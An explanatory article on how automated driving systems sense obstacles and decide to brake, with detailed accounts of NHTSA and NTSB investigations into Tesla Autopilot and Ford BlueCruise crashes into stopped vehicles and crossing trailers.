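# Self-driving cars that fail to detect obstacles, and whether software should make decisions that risk death

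## How a self-driving program detects an obstacle and decides to brake

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed while a human watches the road and stays responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions. Robotaxis run by the company Waymo, for example, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Cars of both kinds have hit obstacles, including parked fire engines, trucks crossing the road, barriers, poles and pedestrians. Often the car's sensors had registered the object, and the failure came somewhere between that first signal and the brakes.

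### From the sensor to the brake pedal

Suppose a delivery van has broken down in the right-hand lane of a highway at dusk, with its lights off, and a self-driving car is coming up behind it at 65 mph (about 29 metres per second). *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design for self-driving cars as a chain of modules, each feeding the next: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Another module works out where the car is, often by comparing sensor data with a detailed stored map.

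A self-driving car first senses its surroundings, using up to three main kinds of sensor. A camera records colour and fine detail, so the program can read signs and find lane markings, but it has to infer distance from the image. An unlit van at dusk is hard for a camera to detect, and *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of how cars combine their sensors, lists night driving and direct sunlight among the conditions in which cameras do badly.

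Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Light takes about 0.67 microseconds to reach a van 100 metres away and come back, and the program uses many such delays to build a three-dimensional map of points. Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but heavy rain, fog, snow, smoke and dust weaken it. It also costs more than a camera.

Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog and rain far better than light. It also measures relative speed from the returning wave's shift in frequency, but the picture it produces is coarse. A table in *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists three other weaknesses: pedestrians reflect radar weakly, metal objects can produce false detections, and radar is less sensitive to stationary objects. The last of these matters in crashes into parked emergency vehicles.

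Waymo's cars use all three types of sensor. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough for driverless service at scale. Tesla relies on cameras alone, and engineers still dispute that choice.

Next, the perception module has to detect the van in the data. It groups a cluster of lidar points, or a patch of pixels, into one candidate object with a position, a size and usually a confidence score. Classification then attaches a label, such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or unknown. A program can detect an object and still label it wrongly, and the error affects later steps, which use the label to work out what the object is likely to do.

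Tracking links the detections of the van from one moment to the next, so that the program can calculate its speed and direction. If two positions measured a tenth of a second apart are each off by up to 0.3 metres, the distance between them can be wrong by 0.6 metres and the calculated speed by 6 metres per second, about the pace of a cyclist. A tracker therefore smooths over a longer run of measurements, which gives a steadier estimate but takes more time. If the program fails to match a new detection to the old track, it may have to start again.

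The program then predicts where each tracked object will go over the next several seconds. A broken-down van will stay where it is, but a program that has learned how vehicles in a travel lane usually behave might assign some probability to the van driving off. A pedestrian at the kerb could plausibly do several things, so the program has to keep more than one prediction for that person.

The planner then compares possible paths, such as braking in lane or moving left if there is a gap. It picks one by weighing the risk of collision against comfort and the traffic rules. The control module turns that path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. If any earlier step loses the van, or gives the planner the wrong speed for it, the car may not brake at all.

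### Systems trained end to end

Many newer systems no longer divide the work so cleanly into separate modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), explains the problems with that division. Engineers tune each module to its own measure of success, and a perception module can do well on detection tests that are only weakly related to good driving. For example, a detector might earn the same credit for a van on the far side of the median as for one directly ahead. Each module also passes on a summary and discards the rest of the sensor data.

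An end-to-end system uses a single model to turn sensor data into a path or steering and speed commands, and training adjusts every part of the model according to how good the resulting driving was. Nebot and Berrio Perez identify Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, as the turning point, because it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one neural network. They describe two stages of training. The model first learns to imitate human drivers. It is then trained on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. The second stage exists because imitation is weakest for the most unusual obstacles. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few dark vans in live lanes, and the recorded drivers did not all react in the same way.

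The label "end to end" is used loosely, however. As Guan and colleagues point out, many systems described this way still produce recognisable intermediate results, such as maps of occupied space, but train them to serve the final plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model of this type. Training signals run through the whole model, yet it still outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together), handles unusual scenes. Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire with a clear lane beside it, where the car could physically pass but the sensible course is to turn around. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, bases the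 claim in its title on that description.

Waymo also runs a separate program on the car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail. Waymo says it does this because it is hard to tell how a network that turns raw pixels directly into steering commands reached its output. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the problem also affects crash investigations. An investigator with a log of detected objects can check whether the van was missing from the log, had the wrong label, or was listed correctly while the planner kept going, which is much harder to determine without a log. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the chipmaker NVIDIA has taken a similar precaution with a design that runs an end-to-end model beside a conventional rule-based one and switches to the rules when confidence drops.

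### How sure the program must be before it brakes

Every driving program acts on uncertain evidence. A dark shape ahead may be a van or the shadow of a bridge. Engineers call it a false positive if the car brakes for the shadow, and a false negative if it fails to brake for the van. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the "levels" of automation, describes a harmless false positive. A driverless vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over, and a remote worker looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

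Designers have to set a threshold for how probable a real obstacle must be before the car brakes. The counts below are invented, for a hypothetical car that meets 1,000 real obstacles and a very large number of shadows, bridges, bags and puffs of steam.

| The car brakes if the probability of a real obstacle is at least | Real obstacles it brakes for | Real obstacles it misses (false negatives) | Times it brakes for nothing (false positives) |
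|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 100 | 20 |
| 50% | 970 | 30 | 50 |
| 10% | 990 | 10 | 130 |
| 1% | 998 | 2 | 380 |

Lowering the threshold always catches more real obstacles, but each further reduction adds more false alarms per additional obstacle caught. Lowering it from 90% to 50% catches 70 more obstacles and adds 30 false alarms, while lowering it from 10% to 1% catches only 8 more obstacles and adds 250 false alarms, or about 31 per obstacle.

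Whether that last step is worth taking depends on how bad the two errors are. Write M for the harm of missing a real obstacle, N for the harm of braking for nothing, and p for the probability that the obstacle is real. Braking does less expected harm than carrying on when

p × M > (1 − p) × N, which is the same as p > N / (N + M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 1%. The harm of a needless stop shouldn't be treated as nearly zero. Nobody dies of one on a quiet street, but somebody might on a highway, because the driver behind may not be expecting it. Lowering the threshold therefore shifts risk from people in front of the car to people behind it. In a driver-assistance car, an owner who gets hard braking under every bridge may well turn the feature off.

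Better sensors and models ease this tradeoff by distinguishing vans from shadows more reliably, which reduces both missed obstacles and needless braking. The program can also slow the car gently while it gathers more evidence, but waiting leaves less distance to stop if the obstacle is real.

### Stopping distance

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v × t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the rate at which the brakes slow the car. The first term is the road that the car covers before the brakes act. The second is the braking itself: a car that loses a metres per second every second needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and multiplying the two gives v²/(2a). Because speed enters that term as a square, twice the speed means four times the braking distance.

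For the car behind the van, v is 29 metres per second. If it has a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it covers 29 × 1.5 = 43.5 metres before it begins to slow, and then 29²/(2 × 7), about 60 metres, while it slows. It needs about 104 metres to stop.

With a reaction time of half a second, the car travels 14.5 metres before it starts braking and about 75 metres in total, 29 metres less than with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. If the van is 75 metres away when it first becomes visible, the car with the half-second reaction just stops short of it. The car with the 1.5-second reaction has only 31.5 metres left to brake, and it hits the van at about 20 metres per second, or 45 mph.

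Software ought to react faster than a human driver. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's system runs at 36 cycles a second, or one every 27.7 milliseconds, and compare this with much slower human reactions. The car moves 0.8 metres in one cycle. But one cycle is only the minimum reaction time, and the actual time can be far longer. If the program needed ten cycles to determine that the van was real and stationary, the car would have travelled 8 metres. If it kept changing its estimate for two seconds, the car would have travelled 58 metres, and a human with a 1.5-second reaction time would have started braking sooner.

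The car needs 60 metres to brake, however short its reaction time. If its sensors first pick up the van at 50 metres, it will hit the van at about 27 mph even if the brakes act instantly. If they detect it at 150 metres, a deceleration of less than 3 metres per second squared is enough to stop in time, so the program can start slowing gently before it is certain.

US brake rules cover only part of this process. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal to measure the stopping distance of a car without a brake pedal from the moment the driving system sends the electronic command to brake. Such a test would measure the brakes but exclude the time the program takes to detect the van.

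### Levels of automation and who must be watching

In a driver-assistance car the reaction time may belong to two parties in turn. If the software does not brake for the van, the human has to notice that it is not braking, and only then react. Whose job this is depends on the level of automation, and the definitions come from SAE International:

| Level | What the system does while it is on | What the human does |
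|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls the speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road, responds to what the system misses, is responsible |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task within set conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does the whole task within set conditions, and brings the car to a safe stop if something goes wrong | Rides as a passenger |
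| 5 | The same, wherever and whenever a human could reasonably drive | Rides as a passenger |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver support, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. For obstacles, the most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. According to the standard, a Level 2 feature has only a limited ability to detect and respond to objects and events, and cannot recognise some of them at all. The definition therefore allows for the feature to miss a van, and relies on the human driver to respond. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a human to do this, so a missed van is the system's own failure.

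The levels describe roles more than skill. The manufacturer sets a feature's level by deciding what it expects of the human, and a driver who stops paying attention at Level 2 is still the driver. A very capable system can therefore be Level 2. Nebot and Berrio Perez use the trade label "L2++" for products such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can handle an entire trip through a city while a human remains responsible throughout. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car may operate at different levels during a single journey.

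Automatic emergency braking is a safety function that brakes when a collision is imminent. SAE International does not count it as driving automation because it acts only for a moment. A car with no driving automation may have it, and so may a car with a Level 2 system.

Each feature also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, light and other conditions its maker designed it for. One system might be designed for divided highways in fair weather, and another for a mapped part of one city. Only Level 5 has no such limits. Under the standard, Level 3 and Level 4 systems should monitor whether they are within their limits and not operate outside them. This expectation does not apply to Levels 1 and 2, so a driver may be able to switch on an assistance feature on a road it was not designed for.

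SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for everything from Level 1 upwards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, also avoids the term, and instead describes Levels 0 to 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor" and Levels 4 and 5 as "System Drives, You Ride". NHTSA tells buyers that every vehicle now on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times.

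### What NHTSA and the NTSB do

Two US agencies produced much of what the public knows about these crashes. One of them, NHTSA, sets and enforces vehicle safety standards, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. It treats both driver-assistance and automated driving systems as motor vehicle equipment, so a dangerous flaw in the software is a safety defect, just as a bad brake hose is. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, a defect case usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, which the agency tries to finish within eight months, and then moves to an engineering analysis, for which it allows 18 months. A manufacturer can recall vehicles voluntarily, or NHTSA can order it to. Manufacturers usually fix driving software with a remote update.

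NHTSA learns of many crashes through its Standing General Order, in force since 2021. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current terms. Companies named in the order must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the system was on at the time or in the 30 seconds before, and if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. For automated driving systems, they must also report crashes that led to a tow, and many lesser ones once a month. Companies do not have to report near misses, because NHTSA judged that this would add too much to their burden.

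There is still no federal standard for how well a driving program must detect obstacles. The law firm Hunton's briefing *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards. Until those standards exist, NHTSA acts mainly after problems occur, through investigations and recalls.

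The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, but only significant highway events. It determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes to regulators, manufacturers and others. It cannot make anyone adopt them, as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has noted.

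## Crashes into parked emergency vehicles with Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were dealing with a fatal crash on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. They had closed four lanes with flares and cones, and their patrol car's emergency lights were flashing. A Tesla drove through the cones at freeway speed and hit the back of the patrol car. According to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*, two officers standing behind the patrol car ran out of the way. Two others sitting inside were seriously injured but left hospital the next day.

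The Tesla's 22-year-old driver, whom investigators found to be sober, told CHP that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, switched on. When Digital Trends (2026) reviewed the case later that month, vehicle data had not confirmed his account, which was still the main evidence. CHP had not released the car's model or software version. The car's logs could show whether the system drove into a brightly lit roadblock or the driver fell asleep with it off.

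Five years earlier, NHTSA had begun investigating crashes in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system has since been involved in similar crashes into stopped cars.

### Why a stopped vehicle is hard to detect

A human driver coming up behind a parked fire engine sees a large red object getting larger, but a radar unit receives only an echo. In moving traffic, the relative speed it measures helps distinguish vehicles from objects fixed to the ground. If a car travelling at 29 metres per second approaches a truck doing 25, the gap closes at 4 metres per second, while the gap to any fixed object ahead closes at 29. The gap to a parked fire engine also closes at 29, so relative speed doesn't distinguish it from a road sign, guard rail or bridge.

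The direction of an echo should show whether it comes from something in the lane, beside it or over it, but the angles are small. At 150 metres, a highway lane is only about 1.4 degrees wide, and a sign hanging 5 metres above the road is less than 2 degrees above the surface. A radar with coarse angular resolution may be unable to tell the difference.

Highways are full of signs and bridges, so even rare radar errors add up. If a car passes ten of them per mile and mistakes one in 10,000 for a parked vehicle, it would brake for nothing once every 1,000 miles, perhaps with a truck close behind. Designers therefore give less weight to radar echoes from stationary objects when the car is moving fast. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains that manufacturers may delay or rule out emergency braking for a stationary vehicle when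 only radar has detected it. The camera must detect the vehicle too, and cameras work worst at night.

A car travelling at 75 mph needs about 185 metres to stop gently and about 80 metres to stop hard, so a program that waits for a clearer radar picture may have to brake hard.

A car in front can shorten the time further by blocking the view. If it is two seconds ahead and swerves one second before reaching a stopped vehicle, the car behind has three seconds to detect the obstacle, confirm that it is real and brake. Engineers call this a cut-out. It is difficult for cruise control because the car can normally speed up when the vehicle it was following leaves the lane.

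### The BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, as long as they keep watching the road. It combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), Ford designed the cruise control not to respond at 62 mph or above to any object that the sensors reported as stationary, because of the risk of false detections at long range. The NTSB puts the cut-off at 65 mph. The owner's manual warned drivers that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not mention the cut-off.

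For this purpose, Ford counted a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors had never detected it moving. The rule would therefore cover a car that had already broken down, but not one that braked to a halt in front of a BlueCruise car.

Automatic emergency braking, which works separately from the cruise control, had no such cut-off for vehicles. But it needed a confidence score of 5, on a scale from 0 to 5, from the combined radar and camera data. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence at highway speed in the dark.

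On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70. It hit a Honda CR-V that was stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver to be impaired, which may be why he had stopped there. The driver of a car ahead of the Ford had noticed the Honda and changed lanes 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, by her own varying estimates. The road gave a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Neither the Ford nor its driver, who was looking mostly at the navigation screen, braked or steered.

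The module that should have saved the Ford's sensor data recorded nothing, possibly because the crash cut its power, so investigators could not tell whether the radar or the camera ever detected the Honda.

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E on BlueCruise was doing about 71 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. This time the module saved two seconds of data from before the impact, covering only the vehicle that the program took to be in front:

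| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead, according to the combined radar and camera data | Confidence (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving, 71 metres ahead and about 5 metres to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 15 metres ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 8 metres ahead | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis, whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. For the next second the program listed nothing in the lane. Yet one second before impact, the Ford's forward camera saved a small picture in which NTSB investigators could make out a car about 100 feet away with what looked like a person beside it. The camera software never registered a threat. The detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from radar alone, which was not enough to trigger the brakes. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

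By then, 0.4 seconds of braking at 7 metres per second squared would have taken only about 6 mph off the car's speed. Two seconds before impact, the Elantra was still about 64 metres away, and braking at that rate from there would have cut the impact speed to about 24 mph. The Ford instead sped up slightly, from 70.7 to 72.3 mph over the last 1.2 seconds, with nobody pressing the accelerator. The NTSB treats the speed as steady, but one would expect a small rise if the cruise control detected nothing ahead in its lane. The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra until late, but two seconds of data is too little to establish when the Genesis changed lanes.

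The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond, due to distraction, overreliance on the system and, in Philadelphia, alcohol. Newsday reported in March 2026 that the Philadelphia driver faced a charge of drunk-driving homicide, with no trial date set. The NTSB also listed Ford's technology among the contributing factors. In San Antonio, the system, including its emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the Honda. In Philadelphia, Ford's design let BlueCruise run far above the speed limit in a work zone.

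According to ArcaMax, Ford replied that the functionality of its emergency braking and speed-limiting cruise control was not a factor in either crash. This is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's findings, unless Ford meant only that neither driver had switched off emergency braking, which is true.

The Mach-E had done well in standard tests of emergency braking, but the car approached a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 mph in the American tests and at about 50 mph in the European ones. A good score was therefore little indication of how the car would perform on a highway at night. From September 2029, a federal rule will require emergency braking in most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in darkness as well as daylight, and at least to activate at up to 90 mph.

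Even partial braking could save many lives. In the NTSB's example, a car travelling at 74 mph starts to brake hard 146 feet before a stopped vehicle and hits it at about 39 mph. According to research the NTSB cites, that reduction in impact speed lowers the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to below 1%.

NHTSA has its own investigation of BlueCruise, covering about 129,000 Mach-Es. By January 2025 it had identified four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones. Ford owners had also complained that they had to brake hard because the cruise control did not slow for a stopped or slow vehicle. These near misses matter because crash counts omit cases where the driver intervenes in time. In June 2025, NHTSA asked Ford for more data on the system (*Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025).

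### NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot

The Autopilot investigation is much larger, though it contains less detail about what the sensors detected. It started on 13 August 2021 as preliminary evaluation PE21-020. NHTSA selected crashes in which a Tesla with Autopilot on had hit a vehicle at a scene where police, firefighters or other crews were already at work. The agency began with eleven crashes from January 2018 to July 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) explains that it later added six, including some into road-maintenance trucks, and removed one because the parked vehicle had been out of traffic with no lights on, which left sixteen.

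All sixteen happened on controlled-access highways. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. A collision warning came on just before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. Many of the cars therefore detected an obstacle, but too late to avoid the crash. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. Counting only crashes in which the system was still on at impact could miss cases like these, which is a good reason for the 30-second window in NHTSA's reporting order.

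In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, and broadened it well beyond emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 crashes up to August 2022, investigators studied video, data recorders and logs in depth. For another 510, from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts, with video and logs for only some. They sorted the crashes as follows:

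| NHTSA's category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver turned off the steering by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
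| There was too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its case on the 467 crashes in the top three rows. The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. They include the crashes into emergency vehicles and others, such as one in North Carolina in which a Tesla hit a child getting off a school bus, so the 14 deaths did not necessarily all happen at emergency scenes.

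NHTSA then measured how long an attentive driver would have had to notice the hazard, which it could do for 109 of the 143 frontal crashes it had studied in depth. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, or 54%, and for more than ten seconds in 19. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight. Among 135 crashes for which NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked only in the last second.

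A car's forward cameras cover much the same stretch of road that the driver sees, so the software had roughly as much time to react as the driver did. In five seconds at 65 mph, a car travels about 145 metres, well over the 60 metres it needs to stop under hard braking. Most of the crashes that NHTSA measured therefore cannot have happened because the obstacle appeared too late.

The crash count shows that a failure recurred, but not how often it happened per mile or whether unassisted drivers would have done better. NHTSA was examining crashes that had come to its attention and did not have the number of miles driven safely for comparison. Even Tesla did not know of every crash, because its cars mostly sent data only when an airbag or a similar device had deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

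NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA attributed the gap to a system that did much of the driving and was easy to switch on, but had weak checks on the driver. It treated this as a defect in the car because drivers' misuse of Autopilot was foreseeable. NHTSA has published much less about why Autopilot did not brake for the obstacles.

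Discounted radar returns may explain some of the earlier crashes, but probably not all of them. Tesla began moving from combined radar and camera sensing to cameras alone in mid-2021, and this explanation cannot apply to cars without radar. NHTSA found the same pattern across every model and hardware version.

### The recall and what followed

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, essentially every Tesla in the United States with Autopilot. Digital Trends reports that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but voluntarily carried out the recall as a software update. According to the terms quoted by Teslarati, the update made visual alerts more prominent, made the steering feature simpler to turn on and off, and added checks when the driver used the feature off controlled-access highways or near traffic lights and signs. A driver who repeatedly failed to stay attentive would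 eventually lose access to the feature. These measures were aimed at the driver and did not improve the car's detection of parked vehicles.

By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts the cars that received the update, whether or not it worked. NHTSA had early doubts that the update was adequate, and it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to investigate on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the engineering analysis.

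NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the agency's reasons for questioning whether the recall worked. Cars with the update had already been in twenty crashes of the same kinds. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also issued other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why the recall had not included them. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) describes an NHTSA test with the cabin camera covered. The agency could find no difference in when cars with and without the update began warning the driver.

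Twenty crashes among two million cars in a few months cannot show whether the update reduced the risk, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. The camera test is stronger evidence because it compared the two versions directly, though only under that one condition. The query appears to be still open, since Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline lists its opening but no outcome.

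### Flashing lights and object detectors

If radar does not explain all the crashes, the emergency lights might have played a part. NHTSA considered this early in its investigation, asking Tesla in October 2021 about software updates meant to help its cars detect emergency lights in the dark. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a team led by Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel later tested how such lights affect detection programs.

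In the main experiment, the researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a parked white Honda Civic fitted with red and blue flashing lights. The lights were off for 15 seconds and then on for 15. The researchers split the film into frames and ran four widely used object detectors on each. Each detector produced a score from 0 to 1 for its confidence that the frame contained a car.

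The detectors' scores stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, and those of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD sometimes fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD's score was 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them. Bright light scatters inside the lens and changes the tones of the image, and the effect varies from frame to frame because the lights flash. A program that ignores objects scoring below, say, 0.5 would repeatedly detect the car and then lose it. Feldman and colleagues found that adding trackers did not solve the problem.

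The effect also appeared in footage from other commercial driver-assistance cameras. It varied with the pattern of flashes and was mainly a problem in the dark. Existing programs for removing lens flare made the pictures look better but hardly improved detection, and they ran too slowly for a moving car. The team built a correction that cleans up the image and adds a detector trained on pictures of emergency vehicles at night. The correction raised the average confidence of two of the detectors by 0.20 and the lower bound by 0.33, and it ran fast enough for driving.

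The experiment shows that flashing lights can stop ordinary detection software from detecting a car, but not that they did this to Autopilot. Feldman and colleagues had Tesla's camera but not its detector, which may well have been trained on many more pictures of emergency vehicles than the general-purpose detectors they tested. They warn that their findings may not match the real causes of the crashes.

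When the team sent its results to NHTSA, the agency replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights in certain circumstances. This supports the idea that the problem exists in cars on the road, though the agency named no manufacturer. Emergency lights cannot explain all the crashes, however, because BlueCruise also did not brake for the cars in Philadelphia and San Antonio, which were ordinary stopped or broken-down vehicles with at most their hazard lights flashing.

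### Braking for nothing

Many Tesla owners have complained of the opposite error, needless braking, which drivers call phantom braking. According to The Brake Report, they typically said the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing in the way. NHTSA investigated and identified no collisions. The number of incidents also fell around the time Tesla updated its software and moved away from radar, and either change could have contributed. NHTSA closed the case, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that this was not a finding that no defect existed.

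A car that stops completely on a freeway is far more dangerous than one that slows briefly. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two such cases from October 2025. On 6 October, at about 9:25 p.m., a 2020 Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. On 31 October, at 3 a.m., another Tesla stopped in the middle of a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Other vehicles ran into both cars (a Ford F-350 pickup in Arizona), and a driver died in each crash. The news site Electrek matched both crashes to redacted reports, which suggest that a Level 2 system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact.

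The reason for the stops is unknown. The software may have braked for an obstacle that was not there, the driver may have braked, or the car may have broken down. Even if a system was on at some point in the 30-second window, that does not show that it caused the stop.

Some driver-assistance systems are also designed to slow or stop the car. If a driver keeps ignoring BlueCruise's warnings to look at the road, for example, the car slows to about 6 mph, or stops if it cannot detect the lane lines. That may be the safest choice when the driver has passed out, but it can also leave the car stopped in a traffic lane at night, where the next vehicle's driver or software has to detect it in time.

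## Tesla crashes into crossing trailers and a road barrier, 2016 to 2019

Between 2016 and 2019, three Tesla drivers died in crashes with Autopilot on. Two of the cars hit the side of a trailer crossing the road, and the third hit a damaged crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier. The NTSB investigated all three crashes. These obstacles had less familiar shapes than the ordinary cars that BlueCruise cars hit from behind in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

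| | Williston, Florida | Mountain View, California | Delray Beach, Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 7 May 2016 | 23 March 2018 | 1 March 2019 |
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2017 Model X | 2018 Model 3 |
| Speed at impact (limit) | 74 mph (65) | 71 mph (65) | 69 mph (55) |
| Obstacle | Side of a trailer | Crash cushion and barrier | Side of a trailer |
| Collision warning | None | None | None |
| Automatic braking | None | None | None |
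| Braking by the driver | None | None | None |

### The trailers at Williston and Delray Beach

On a clear afternoon near Williston, a truck turned left across a divided highway in front of a Model S. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and travelled another 910 feet. NHTSA (2017) calculated that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, the car covered about 230 metres in that time, roughly three times its stopping distance under hard braking.

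According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's data contained no sign that Autopilot had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The cruise control had detected no vehicle ahead in the last 95 seconds before the crash. The sun was high and behind the car, so glare is an unlikely explanation.

Investigators recovered no camera images of the crash. According to an unnamed source in the news report *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016), Tesla gave US Senate staff two theories. Either the camera and the radar both failed to detect the trailer, or the camera failed and the software discarded the radar signal as false, perhaps because it mistook the trailer for an overpass or a sign.

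Tesla's statement, which Electrek quoted, fits the second theory better. Tesla said that since January 2016, Autopilot had braked for anything that interrupted the "ground plane", the road surface ahead, as long as the radar data agreed. It blamed the trailer's high, white side and a radar signal that would have looked much like an overhead sign's. The gap under the trailer may also have contributed, because it would have left some of the road surface visible.

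The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on Autopilot. Autopilot's design contributed because it let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods.

Nearly three years later, a very similar crash happened in Delray Beach. Shortly before dawn, a truck pulled out of a farm driveway without fully stopping and crossed a highway at about 11 mph. A Model 3 hit the trailer just behind its midpoint and lost its roof. Autopilot began steering 9.9 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

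Security video shows that the truck began to cross less than about four seconds before the crash. At 69 mph, a car needs about 68 metres to stop under hard braking, and it covers that distance in 2.2 seconds if it does not slow down. The software therefore had less than two seconds after the truck began to cross to detect it and still stop in time. Even braking hard only in the last 31 metres, which the car covered in one second, would have cut the impact speed to about 51 mph.

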